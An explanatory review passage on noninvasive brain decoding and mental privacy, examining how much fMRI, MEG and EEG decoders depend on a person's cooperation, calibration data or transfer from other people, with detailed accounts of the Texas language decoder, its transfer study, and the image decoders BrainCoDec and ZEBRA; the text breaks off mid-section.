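# Limits of AI brain decoding without a person's cooperation or calibration data

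## What a brain decoder needs from the person it is used on

A brain decoder is a model that estimates, from a recording of someone's brain activity, what that person perceived, imagined or did. An encoding model does the reverse, predicting brain activity from a stimulus such as words or images. Researchers usually train a decoder on labelled data, which pairs brain recordings with what the person was seeing, hearing or doing at the time. Using sensors outside the skull, such decoders can now pick out the picture a volunteer is looking at or recover the gist of a story the volunteer is hearing. Electrodes implanted in the brain allow far more accurate decoding, but few people will ever have them, so worries about decoding someone against their will mostly concern recordings made from outside the skull.

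Those worries concern mental privacy, a person's control over access to their thoughts, feelings and other mental states. The best-known decoding results came from volunteers who kept still for hours and paid attention. How much can be decoded without that help depends partly on the recording equipment.

### fMRI, MEG and EEG

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the change that occurs when active brain tissue draws in oxygenated blood, and measures it in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The spatial detail is good, a few millimetres according to *Pre-Operative Functional Mapping in Patients with Brain Tumors by fMRI and MEG*, but the timing is poor. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, reports that the response peaks three to six seconds after the neural activity, so the responses to many spoken words overlap. The scanner usually needs a large cooled magnet,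 though *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* notes that portable low-field machines are emerging.

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure the brain's electrical currents directly, millisecond by millisecond. EEG detects the voltages these currents produce on the scalp, and MEG detects their magnetic fields. The skull distorts the voltages but hardly disturbs the magnetic fields, as *Paediatric magnetoencephalography and its role in neurodevelopmental disorders* explains, so MEG can locate a signal more precisely. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical precision of 5 to 10 millimetres for MEG. EEG is cheap and portable, and companies sell it as a consumer headset. A conventional MEG machine holds its sensors in liquid helium inside a rigid helmet.

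Brain decoding requires the person to keep still, though how still depends on the recording method. *Expanding the toolkit* (Taylor and Rhodes, 2026) compares methods for toddlers who cannot or will not follow an instruction to lie still, and the same physics applies to an adult who refuses. Because fMRI is so sensitive to motion, researchers mostly scan toddlers asleep, which solves the movement problem but removes most of the brain activity a decoder would be used to read. In conventional MEG, a head movement of millimetres blurs the location of the signal, though software can partly correct for it afterwards. A movement of centimetres makes it impossible to work out where in the brain the signal came from. EEG tolerates some movement but also records muscle activity, so a person can deliberately add noise by clenching their jaw.

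Moving the head is a weaker defence against a newer kind of MEG that uses optically pumped magnetometers. These sensors need no liquid helium and sit in a helmet or cap that moves with the head. Taylor and Rhodes report that these systems cope with large head movements that would ruin a conventional recording, and that muscle activity disturbs them much less than it disturbs EEG. They still need a magnetically shielded room and cost more than EEG, so they will probably stay in specialised research centres for the near future. For now, an unwilling person can spoil an fMRI scan or a conventional MEG recording by fidgeting, but fidgeting would do much less against a wearable system, and the person would have to rely more on what they do with their mind.

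### Why a decoder fitted to one person fails on another

A decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which content in the brains it was trained on. An unseen person, someone whose recordings were not used in training, has different patterns, partly because brains differ in size and folding. *Duala* (2026), a method for adapting image decoders to new people, uses fMRI data in which the decoder's input ranges from 13,000 to 18,000 voxels depending on the person, so one person's recording does not have the right length for another person's decoder.

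Software can warp every brain onto a standard anatomical template, but *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* notes that the locations of functions still differ greatly between people. Development and individual experience shape these locations. Sensors add further differences. For example, a rigid MEG helmet sized for a large adult head sits further from a small head and picks up a weaker signal.

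*Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that shows how much this matters. People watched the same film in an fMRI scanner, and researchers tested whether a classifier could identify which short segment one person was watching from the other people's responses. With anatomical alignment alone, it was right 1.0% of the time. With functional alignment, which learns a mapping between people's brain activity, it was right 10.4% or 13.7% of the time, depending on the version. Guessing would have been right less than 0.1% of the time.

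Functional alignment works because brains agree on relations better than on locations. If two pictures evoke similar patterns in one person, they tend to evoke similar patterns in another, even though the patterns themselves look different. Write person *i*'s recording as a table *B<sub>i</sub>* with one row per moment of the film and one column per voxel. The method looks for a transformation *R<sub>i</sub>* for each person so that the transformed tables *B<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>* lie as close as possible to their common average *M*:

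*M* = (1/*N*) Σ *B<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>*, with each *R<sub>i</sub>* chosen to make Σ ‖*B<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>* − *M*‖ as small as possible.

In the standard version, *R<sub>i</sub>* is a rotation or reflection. It transforms a person's whole set of patterns without changing the distances between them, so the relations between them stay the same. Once the new person's *R<sub>i</sub>* is known, a decoder trained on other people can decode the transformed recording. *Through their eyes* used up to 952 images that several people had all seen to map each person's fMRI activity onto one participant's, then ran that participant's decoder on the result.

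However, researchers normally need recordings of the new person to obtain *R<sub>i</sub>*. These recordings are one kind of calibration data, which are earlier recordings of a person that researchers use to fit the decoder to them.

### Training, data and resistance

Claims that decoding "requires cooperation" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

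A brain decoder may need the person's cooperation in training, which means lying or sitting still and attending to the stimuli so that the calibration data are usable. It might not need any of the person's data if a model trained on enough other people also worked on this person. The person may also be able to defeat the decoder by withholding cooperation in use through a countermeasure, a deliberate mental or physical act such as counting backwards or moving the head.

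A decoder can need a person's cooperation at one stage but not at another. One decoder might need no calibration data from the person but fail if they do mental arithmetic while it is being used. Another might require ten hours of scanning a willing person, then be hard for that person to resist. A third could use data that the person gave freely years earlier for a different purpose.

Scientists who build decoders have conflated these requirements. *Dynadiff* (2025), a paper on reconstructing images from fMRI, notes that accuracy drops sharply for imagined content and that tasks like counting backwards impair decoding. It concludes that consent is "not just an ethical necessity but also a technical one". The counting result comes from tests of a language decoder built in Texas, and shows only that a person can disrupt a decoder while it is in use. The drop for imagined content concerns what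 is being decoded. Neither finding shows whether a decoder needs the person's data. Consent is also different from cooperation. Someone who lies still in a scanner for a medical reason is cooperating fully with the recording but has not agreed to any decoding.

*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) makes a narrower argument. It accepts that researchers can decode images people look at, and offers reassurance only about content that arises inside the mind, such as recall and private reasoning. Decoding such content had reached statistical significance only when people actively took part in a controlled task, and even then it performed poorly. The researchers took this to suggest that decoding a spontaneous train of thought in real time, without consent, will not be possible. The evidence is stronger for saying that this is not possible with these decoders than for predicting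 that it will not become possible.

### Five levels of data from the person

Experiments differ widely in what they require from the person being decoded, and descriptions such as "training-free" or "cross-subject" obscure these differences. Most experiments fall into one of five levels.

1. **Nothing beyond the recording to be decoded.** This is the strict form of zero-shot decoding, a term for decoding an unseen person with no labelled data from that person. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) described zero-shot transfer between people as "largely unsolved" for fMRI image decoding in January 2026, and cited evidence from 177 people that success depends strongly on how many others the decoder has trained on.
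2. **Further unlabelled recordings.** The decoder has more of the person's brain activity but no record of what went with it. Many papers also call this zero-shot.
3. **A few labelled examples**, or few-shot decoding. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents an fMRI method that skips fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on one person's data. It still needs labelled examples from that person: in the main test, 200 images with the brain responses to them.
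4. **About an hour.** *Duala* adapts a decoder with a single scanning session, 2.5% of the full dataset. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026), researchers decoded what participants saw from their second visit onwards, within about ten seconds of each image.
5. **Many hours.** The dataset that Mantegna and colleagues use holds about 80 hours of MEG from one listener. Their competition also tests decoders on people with far less: 32 for whom they first released 40, 20 or 10 minutes each, and eight for whom they released no training data.

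More data from the person does not always mean a better score, because the score also depends on how the decoder is tested. *CHORUS* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an EEG decoder on picking which of 200 pictures a new person had looked at. One version was right about 28% of the time with no calibration, 60% with 200 labelled pairs, and 78% with an unlabelled batch of responses. The unlabelled score is higher because the method processed all 200 test responses together, was given the 200 candidate pictures, and could use the fact that each response belonged to a different picture. In the labelled test, the decoder scored each response separately.

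The 28% figure also required effort from the participants, because each response was an average over 80 showings of the same picture. Someone who looked away or shut their eyes would have given the decoder very little information, whatever level of data it nominally required.

### Calibration data collected for something else

The labels in labelled data are often just a record of what was on the screen, so a person need not provide them knowingly. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* fitted functional alignment using about an hour of brain recordings from people watching the second half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Anyone who holds a recording like that, and knows which film was playing, has what they need to align the person's brain activity with that of others who saw the film.

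The film used to align two people's brain responses need not resemble the content to be decoded. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes an encoding model that was trained on one person's responses to five hours of spoken stories, then transferred to another person using brain responses to silent films. Another version of alignment needs no shared film. It compares how regions of each brain fluctuate together, and it can run on scans of people lying at rest. Haxby and colleagues, who describe this method, cautioned in 2020 that nobody had yet established how well alignment from resting scans carries over to a wide range of content.

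Data recorded while people look at images can also be used to decode what they imagine. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct mental images, and every method whose reconstruction scores it compares learned from people looking at real images. A volunteer who agreed to a viewing experiment may thus have supplied the training data for a decoder of their imagination. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) calls the general risk "inference leakage", in which someone extracts more from a recording than the original task required, even though the recording itself has not leaked. A decoder's need for an hour of calibration data therefore protects only people who have not already had that data recorded.

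### What counts as success

Many headline results come from retrieval, in which the decoder picks the right item from a fixed list. Producing text or images freely is harder to do and harder to judge. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish choosing a candidate, recovering the meaning and recovering the exact words, and insist that each needs its own test even when all of them output text. Zuo and colleagues tried both retrieval and reconstruction. When they had an image generator draw what the unseen person saw, a standard check matched the drawing to the right picture rather than one wrong alternative 72% of the time (chance is 50%). They used a simpler calibration than in the retrieval test, to keep the test pictures out of the process, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the drop from picking one picture out of 200 to modestly beating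 chance on a two-way choice is large.

Another problem is that image generators produce realistic pictures whatever they are given. Zhang and colleagues cite work that produced convincing "reconstructions" from randomised brain data by generating many images and keeping those that happened to fit. A striking picture is therefore weak evidence of decoding unless the researchers also show what the same system produces from noise.

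Imagined content is even harder to decode than perceived content because the brain signal is weaker and coarser. There is also no record of what the person imagined, so researchers have to score the decoder's output against a stand-in, such as the cue they gave or a picture the person memorised beforehand. They cannot tell from that score whether the person imagined something else.

Every score has to be compared with its chance level, the score that guessing without brain data would reach. In the test that Mantegna and colleagues set, a person hears a word and the decoder may name ten candidates from a list of 50. The score is top-10 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right word is among the ten. Ten different words drawn at random include the right one with probability 10/50, so chance is 20%. With a single guess it would be 1/50, or 2%. Always naming the ten most common words could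 otherwise beat chance, so the organisers compute the hit rate for each word separately and average the 50 rates. That strategy then scores 100% on ten words and 0% on the other forty, which again averages to 20%.

A reference model in that competition scored 43%, about twice chance, on people with little data of their own. The scoring gave a correct word ranked tenth the same credit as one ranked first. The fMRI method that used 200 labelled examples picked the right image out of 907 on its first guess 22.7% of the time, roughly 200 times the chance rate of about 0.1%. In both tests the right answer was always among the options, but someone trying to read an unwilling person's private thoughts would usually have no such list.

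## An fMRI language decoder tested for cooperation and transfer

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a decoder that generates text from fMRI recordings without choosing from a list of candidates. They tested it on people who had not helped to train it and on people who were trying to defeat it. Tang, LeBel and colleagues summarised both tests in a conference abstract, *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, and *Nature Neuroscience* published the full paper in May 2023. Later papers still rely on those tests when they describe cooperation as a safeguard. Two members of the team have since shown that a language decoder can work with far less of a person's own data than the first test suggested.

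### How the decoder produces text

A single fMRI image can contain the responses to as many as 20 words, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, so a decoder cannot identify the words one by one. The Texas decoder instead generates a passage, predicts the brain activity that the passage would evoke, and compares the prediction with the recording.

The prediction comes from an encoding model, which the researchers fitted separately to each participant. Three people each spent about 16 hours in the scanner, over 15 sessions, listening to stories from podcasts and radio shows. The researchers ran each word, with the few words before it, through GPT-1, a 2018 language model, to get a list of numbers representing the word's meaning in context. They then used linear regression to learn how each voxel's activity depends on those numbers. Suvakovic,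 Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the method in *The Capacity of Thought*, report that it uses five words of context, the 10,000 voxels that the model predicts best, and several time delays, because blood flow lags behind neural activity.

Decoding a new recording then goes in a loop:

1. GPT-1 takes the text decoded so far and proposes words that are likely to come next. This saves the decoder from checking every word in English.
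2. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended passage would evoke.
3. The decoder compares each prediction with the recording and keeps the passages that match best.
4. It extends those passages in the same way until it reaches the end of the recording.

Because the decoder keeps several passages at once, it can drop an early guess that later brain activity contradicts.

In terms of probability, the decoder looks for the text *S* that is most probable given the recording *R*. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

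P(*S* | *R*) ∝ P(*R* | *S*) × P(*S*)

The language model supplies P(*S*), which is how plausible the text is as English. The encoding model supplies P(*R* | *S*), which is how well the text accounts for the recording. If the prediction errors follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, then

log P(*R* | *S*) = −½ (*R* − *R̂*(*S*))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*R* − *R̂*(*S*)) + constant,

where *R̂*(*S*) is the activity that the encoding model predicts for that text. A passage scores well when its predicted activity is close to the recording, and Σ makes errors in noisy voxels count for less.

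The encoding model, which describes how one person's voxels respond to meaning, is the only part of the decoder specific to that person. GPT-1 is the same for everyone. The decoder therefore needs a person's cooperation in training unless someone can obtain the encoding model, or a substitute for it, in another way.

The decoder paraphrases what a person hears. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The researchers picked such examples by hand, but the overall results were also good for a noninvasive recording. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. Scientific American reports that the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72% to 82% of the time points in the stories.

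The decoder got most of the exact words wrong. Science News Explores' *Neuroscientists use brain scans to decode people’s thoughts* gives a word error rate of about 94%, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true text. Alexander Huth, the senior author, fairly objected that this measure gives no credit for paraphrase. But the paraphrases also lose names and confuse pronouns. Huth said, "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom", which is often what someone investigating a person would most want to know.

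The same decoder, trained only on speech, also produced rough descriptions of events in silent films and did better than chance on stories that people imagined telling. The film result suggested that the decoder was picking up meaning rather than anything specific to spoken words, and the later transfer study built on this finding.

### Decoders trained on other people

To test whether the decoder needs a person's own data, Tang and colleagues tried decoders trained on other people's recordings. These performed "substantially worse" than decoders trained on the person's own recordings, which the team took to suggest that training requires cooperation. Public summaries made stronger claims. NIH, which funded the work, reported in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) that a decoder trained on one person cannot decode another. UT Austin said in its list of frequently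 asked questions that training could not be skipped, because the results for other people had been unintelligible.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the decoders failed on other people with the methods the team used. A better way of matching brains, such as the functional alignment that Haxby and colleagues describe, can greatly change such a result.

Scientists disagreed at the time about whether decoders would always need so much customisation for each person. Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, guessed in Scientific American that they would need less as researchers found more commonalities between brains. Huth expected the opposite because he thought more accurate models would be more detailed and therefore more personal. Huth and his colleagues also warned that future decoders might get around the need for cooperation, both in training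 and in use, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### Participants who tried to resist

The second test used participants whose decoders already worked. While a story played in the scanner, they named and imagined animals or silently told a different story. Both countermeasures defeated the decoder, and Huth called its output gibberish. UT Austin says participants could "easily and completely" prevent the decoder from recovering what they heard.

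The evidence that arithmetic works is weaker. Science News Explores lists maths problems among the successful tactics and *Dynadiff* mentions counting backwards, but NIH and UT Austin name only thinking about animals or another story. Arithmetic may also be less effective, because the decoder relies on brain activity related to meaning. A task that fills the mind with other meanings interferes with the decoder directly, while a string of numbers may leave more of the story's meaning intact.

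Another experiment by Tang and colleagues helps explain why resistance works. They played participants a recording with more than one speaker and, on each repeat, told them to attend to a different one. The decoder reconstructed what the attended speaker said. The sound was the same each time, so the output depended on attention. Someone who tells themselves a different story also shifts their attention from the speech to their own thoughts.

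This makes the test less reassuring than it sounds. The experiment measured only whether participants could hide what they were hearing, but an interrogator who plays a story to a prisoner already knows the story and wants to know what the prisoner is thinking. A person who silently tells a different story may reveal that story instead, because the decoder has some ability to pick up imagined stories. The tactic protects them only if the replacement story is harmless and they can keep telling it.

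The participants also did not face an opponent who adapted to their resistance. Their decoders were trained on hours of brain recordings made while they listened attentively. Such an opponent could add recordings of distracted listening to the training data, or repeat a passage until the person's concentration lapsed. Nobody appears to have tried either approach on this decoder.

### What three volunteers can show

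The decoder's main results come from three people, and an NIH photo caption describes the training data as coming from members of the lab. Each person provided 16 hours of recordings, so the researchers could measure individual results reliably instead of averaging noisy data across many people. Three people are enough for some purposes, such as showing that resistance is possible, which only requires that decoding works in a person and stops working when that person resists.

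Three participants are too few to estimate precisely how many other people could resist the decoder. If a fraction *f* of the population cannot resist it, the probability that three people picked at random would all succeed is (1 − *f*)³. When *f* is 0.63, this is 0.37³, or about 5%. So even if all three participants succeeded every time, the usual 95% standard would not rule out that as many as 63% of people would fail.

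The participants were not a random sample, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the result. Members of a brain decoding lab probably know better than most people what will confuse a decoder, and they had nothing to fear if they failed. A frightened or exhausted person might do worse, and a person who does not know that anyone is decoding the scan has no reason to resist. On the other hand, Huth said good training data comes from up to 15 hours of "being perfectly still, and paying good attention". Most people would be less patient, so decoders trained on their data might be worse and easier to defeat.

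### Fitting a new person to people already scanned

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, found a way to replace most of a person's training data with other people's. They reported the main results in a conference abstract, and *Current Biology* published the full study in 2025. There were again three participants, and each took a turn as the new person, with the other two as reference participants.

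The reference participants had listened to ten hours of stories, and the researchers trained a decoder on each person's data in the usual way. All three participants had also heard some of the same stories and watched the same 70 minutes of silent films. The researchers used these shared stimuli for functional alignment.

Tang and Huth used a linear converter, which is more flexible than a rotation. It predicts each voxel of a reference participant as a weighted sum of the new person's voxels. Let *G* be the table of the new person's activity during the films, with one row per image and one column per voxel, and let *F* be the corresponding table for a reference participant. The converter is a table of weights *C* chosen so that *GC* is close to *F*.

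There is a difficulty in finding *C*. At one fMRI image every two seconds, 70 minutes of film gives about 2,100 rows, while each brain has many thousands of voxels. With so few rows, a great many sets of weights would fit the films perfectly and then fail on anything else. A standard remedy is ridge regression, which the same researchers use for converters in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*. It chooses *C* to minimise

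‖*F* − *GC*‖² + λ‖*C*‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which usually come from fitting noise. The researchers choose the λ that gives the best predictions on held-out stretches of the recording.

The new person then listens to a story not used in training. Multiplying the new recording by *C* gives an estimate of how the reference participant's brain would have responded to that story, and the reference participant's decoder turns the estimate into text. Tang and Huth combined the predictions from both reference participants so that the result depended less on the peculiarities of either.

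This kind of alignment normally requires both people to have seen or heard the same thing, such as a film or a set of pictures. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* presents a conversion method without this requirement. Suitable recordings are therefore easier to find, but researchers still have to fit the converter to recordings of the new person.

### Results of the transfer study

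Tang and Huth scored the decoded text with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so a paraphrase can score well. They then calculated how far each score was above or below the average chance score, in standard deviations of the chance scores.

| Data from the new person | Whose recordings trained the decoder | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes of silent films | The other two participants | 8.3 |
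| 70 minutes of stories | The other two participants | 9.2 |
| 10 hours of stories | The new person | 15.3 |

The film-based decoder reached 54% of the score of the decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data, and the story-based decoder reached 60%. These percentages compare how far the decoded text scored above chance, not how much of the story each decoder recovered.

When the new person gave only a small amount of data, the transferred decoder also beat a decoder trained on that data alone. Tang and Huth tested this with about 8 to 128 minutes of stories and about 8 to 64 minutes of films. The films were silent, so they transcribed the films' audio descriptions to get text for training the decoders that used only the person's own film data.

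Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* describes a test story whose speaker was unhappy with a job as a waitress in an ice cream parlour. The decoder aligned on films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by text about having to take orders. It omitted the parlour but captured the subject and the feeling. Tang and Huth judged the transferred decoders less precise and less consistent than the one trained on the person's own data.

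Schrimpf and Huth were therefore both partly right. Brains are similar enough for a decoder to transfer to a new person after about an hour of alignment, but a decoder fitted to that person for ten hours works much better.

### What film-watching data can reveal

The transfer study shows that researchers can decode language from a person who has never given them language data. Tang and Huth pointed out that their method can "obscure the relationship" between the data a person gives and what a decoder can later recover, and called for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy. Zhang and colleagues similarly noted that when a method needs less data from a person, the person has less to agree to. They considered this a future risk, since these decoders have so far recovered only what consenting people perceived.

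The alignment could use an old recording of the person watching a known film, because willing volunteers could watch the same film years later. New volunteers might not be needed if the person was recorded watching the short films used in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*. The Texas team has released that paper's story and film recordings, along with its code, so anyone can use its participants as references. The decoder would still need a new recording of the brain activity it was supposed to decode.

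But the method still required cooperation, because the new person had to lie still for over an hour and watch the films. If they had shut their eyes or thought about something else, their brain activity would have had little to do with the reference participants' activity, and the converter would have learned nothing useful. The converter also relied on that hour of the new person's own data, and the study did not test the decoder on anyone who had given none.

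It is not certain that people can resist a transferred decoder. Airhart (2025), in the university news release *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, states that the results are unusable if participants resist, as with the original decoder. However, the 2024 abstract cites the 2023 experiment on this point and describes no new one. It is reasonable to infer from the earlier experiment that resistance would still work, because a transferred decoder relies on the same kind of meaning-related activity, and thinking about animals should disturb that activity in the same way. Yang and colleagues treat missing controls in decoding studies as showing neither that a capability exists nor that it is absent, and the same caution applies to a missing resistance test.

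### People with aphasia

The transfer study was meant to help people with aphasia, a disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to produce or understand language. People who cannot follow a spoken story cannot supply 16 hours of useful responses to stories, but many can watch a film. Tang and Huth's participants were healthy, so the researchers first simulated the effects of brain lesions in their analysis. Airhart reports that the decoder could still turn the story into text.

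Tang, Millanski and colleagues then scanned two people with aphasia and three healthy people for *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (2025). One patient had mild to moderate difficulty, mainly in producing language. The other had severe difficulty both producing and understanding it. All five participants watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories. The researchers trained decoders on a larger set of recordings from the healthy participants, then transferred the decoders to the patients and recovered the gist of new films and stories. A fuller account, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke* (2026), reported that the decoders could also describe concepts the patients were imagining.

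Two patients are too few to show how often this would work, but they are a demanding test of transfer because a stroke can destroy tissue that a decoder would normally use, and the reference participants had intact brains. The organisation of meaning in the patients' undamaged regions was consistent with that of the healthy participants. It probably helps that meaning is spread widely enough for a decoder to work from a single region, as the 2023 study found.

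The patients cooperated and gave about four hours of data. Their results extend the range of people a transferred decoder can work for, but also raise a consent problem that did not arise with the lab volunteers. Because films are enough for alignment, a person can supply usable data without being able to understand a spoken explanation of how it will be used.

### More reference participants or more data from the person

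If transferred decoders improved as researchers scanned more volunteers, people who withhold their own data would become less protected without doing anything. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* offers some evidence that this could happen. Tang and Huth treated each of four participants in turn as the new person. They tested encoding models, so the results bear on decoding only indirectly, but the part of the 2023 decoder fitted to each person is an encoding model.

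For each voxel, Tang and Huth listed the 20 words out of 10,470 that should activate it most. They compared the transferred model's list with that of a model trained on five hours of the person's own data. The lists could overlap by more than 10%, compared with 0.19% (20/10,470) by chance. The transferred model also predicted responses to a new story better than a model trained on the same amount of the new person's data, even when that amount exceeded three hours. Scanning the reference participants for longer and adding more of them both improved the transferred model, but most of the gain from adding people came with the second reference participant. Tang and Huth describe their participants as few and relatively similar.

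Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, got a less favourable result from pooling people's data. They trained decoders to pick out which passage a person had heard from about 2,000 candidates. The right passage was among the top ten 27% of the time on average for the three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, and 6% of the time for the five with about four hours. Guessing would give 10/2,000, or 0.5% (the paper's figure of 0.05% is the rate for a single guess). Training one decoder on several people did not improve on training a separate decoder for each, and it reduced accuracy for some participants.

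Tang and Huth used other people's recordings to make up for data that the new person had not provided, whereas Jalouzot and colleagues already had hours of recordings from everyone they decoded. Jalouzot and colleagues gave each person a separate first layer in the network, without explicitly modelling how people differ. The two studies' results suggest that other people's recordings help most when the person has given little data, and that they are a poor replacement for many hours of the person's own. Jalouzot and colleagues saw accuracy still rising at 13.5 hours, and thought that pooling might need a much larger group than eight to help.

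Newer decoders that combine data from many people also have a component specific to each person. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) describes a decoder that maps different people's fMRI activity into a shared space and turns the result into text. Every step after the mapping is the same for all participants. But the mapping has 256 weights for every voxel, and researchers have to learn these from each person's recordings, so they would have no weights for someone outside the training group.

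### Attempts to reproduce the decoder

Suvakovic and colleagues reproduced the decoding method, but not the privacy tests, and their decoder performed somewhat less well than the original. They used recordings from the same laboratory and scored the output for one participant on three stories. On METEOR, a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap that gives credit for synonyms, the rebuilt decoder averaged 0.134, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 in the original study on a different story. Using more voxels and a newer language model to propose words raised the average to 0.144. The word error rate was above 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

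No later study appears to have repeated the resistance test on an fMRI language decoder. A November 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues still based its description of the safeguard on the original result, in which decoding failed when the decoder had trained on other people or when the participant resisted. Research on decoders trained on other people has advanced considerably, but the evidence on resistance still comes from one experiment with a handful of volunteers.

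Suvakovic and colleagues built a second decoder that fed brain activity directly into Llama 3.2, a more recent language model. Its failure matters for anyone who does manage to resist decoding. The decoder picked the next word of a story from 100 options correctly 43% of the time, against 1% by chance. When the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros, the score stayed at about 43%. When they instead removed the preceding text, accuracy fell to about zero. The language model had been predicting the next word from the preceding text, and the brain data had contributed nothing useful.

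Much the same happens when a person defeats a decoder. Their brain activity no longer carries the content the decoder is meant to recover, but the language model can still produce plausible English. An investigator who believed this text could attribute to the person words that came entirely from the language model. According to The Decoder, the Texas researchers also warned that people might deliberately misinterpret inaccurate results.

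## Recognising what unseen people are looking at

Transferring the Texas language decoder to a new person took about 70 minutes of that person's brain recordings. But some decoders that identify the picture someone is looking at now beat chance on people who have given no calibration data, though they are much less accurate than a decoder fitted to the person.

Public recordings have helped by letting researchers train a decoder on all but one volunteer, test it on the one left out, and compare their scores with those of other groups. The main fMRI collection is the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph, in an unusually powerful scanner. The main EEG collection is THINGS-EEG2, with ten people.

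A vision model such as CLIP turns any picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. An image decoder uses brain activity to estimate the embedding of the picture a person is looking at, then either finds the closest match among candidate pictures or passes the estimate to an image generator. A picture's embedding is the same whoever looks at it, so for a new person researchers only have to adapt the step from brain activity to embedding.

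### BrainCoDec: 200 labelled examples

BrainCoDec, the fMRI method in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding*, uses a few pictures paired with the new person's brain responses. From these it estimates how each voxel responds to pictures, then inverts those response functions to identify the picture the person was viewing during a new recording.

Let *e* be a picture's embedding and *f<sub>k</sub>*(*e*) voxel *k*'s expected response to it. The first stage estimates *f<sub>k</sub>* for each voxel separately. If *f<sub>k</sub>* is a weighted sum of the embedding's 512 numbers, ordinary regression would struggle, because 200 examples cannot determine 512 weights. BrainCoDec uses a neural network that has already learned from other people how voxels tend to respond, so it can make a good guess from few examples. The network takes these examples as input, like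 examples in a chatbot prompt, and its internal weights stay the same.

In the second stage, a new recording supplies the activity *β<sub>k</sub>* of each voxel. In principle, the embedding is the one that best accounts for all the voxels together:

*e*\* = argmin<sub>*e*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*f<sub>k</sub>*(*e*) − *β<sub>k</sub>*)²

Errors in the estimated response functions spoil this calculation. When the researchers solved it directly, the right picture ranked first only 1.7% of the time. BrainCoDec gives the response functions and the activity to a second network, which has learned to invert imperfect response functions. This network accepts any number of voxels in any order, so it can handle recordings of different lengths from different people. The new person's examples can show any pictures, including ones nobody in the training group saw.

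BrainCoDec's 22.7% first-guess accuracy among 907 pictures is an average over four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, each tested with a decoder trained on the other three. Individual scores ranged from 19.2% to 25.5%. The right picture was in the top five 54.0% of the time, against 0.55% by chance. First-guess accuracy would have averaged 27.2% if the decoder had also trained on the person's own recordings, so being new to the decoder lowered a person's accuracy fairly little. Using all roughly 9,000 available examples gave about the same accuracy as using 200.

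The person has to provide more than 200 brief responses, despite the words "training-free" in the paper's title. The researchers averaged the responses to repeated showings and kept only voxels that responded consistently to repeated pictures. Selecting those voxels requires repeated recordings of that person.

The paper compares BrainCoDec with MindEye2, a 2024 decoder that ranked the right picture first 3.3% of the time. But MindEye2 had no labelled examples in that test and relied on anatomical alignment to handle the new brain. Zuo and colleagues used versions of MindEye2 that other researchers had fitted to the same four people, using one hour-long scanning session each. These versions identified the right picture among 1,000 in 66% of cases. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Zuo and colleagues corrected each match using the whole set of responses. Even so, fitting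 MindEye2 with an hour of scans appears to give much better accuracy than BrainCoDec gets from 200 examples.

BrainCoDec also worked with a different scanner, which had a weaker magnet, and with different pictures. Using 20 examples from each of three people in the BOLD5000 dataset, it picked the right picture out of 20 in 31% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Each picture appeared four times at ten-second intervals, so 20 examples correspond to roughly 13 minutes of scanning. Accuracy depended heavily on the vision model and fell to 14% and 24% with two alternatives to CLIP.

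### ZEBRA: no data from the new person

*ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder of the same name that uses no calibration data. It is designed to separate the part of the brain signal that reflects the picture from the part that reflects whose brain it is.

A network first turns an fMRI recording into a set of features, *E*. A second network extracts the part that should be common to everyone, *E<sub>i</sub>*, which leaves a person-specific remainder:

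*E<sub>s</sub>* = *E* − *E<sub>i</sub>*

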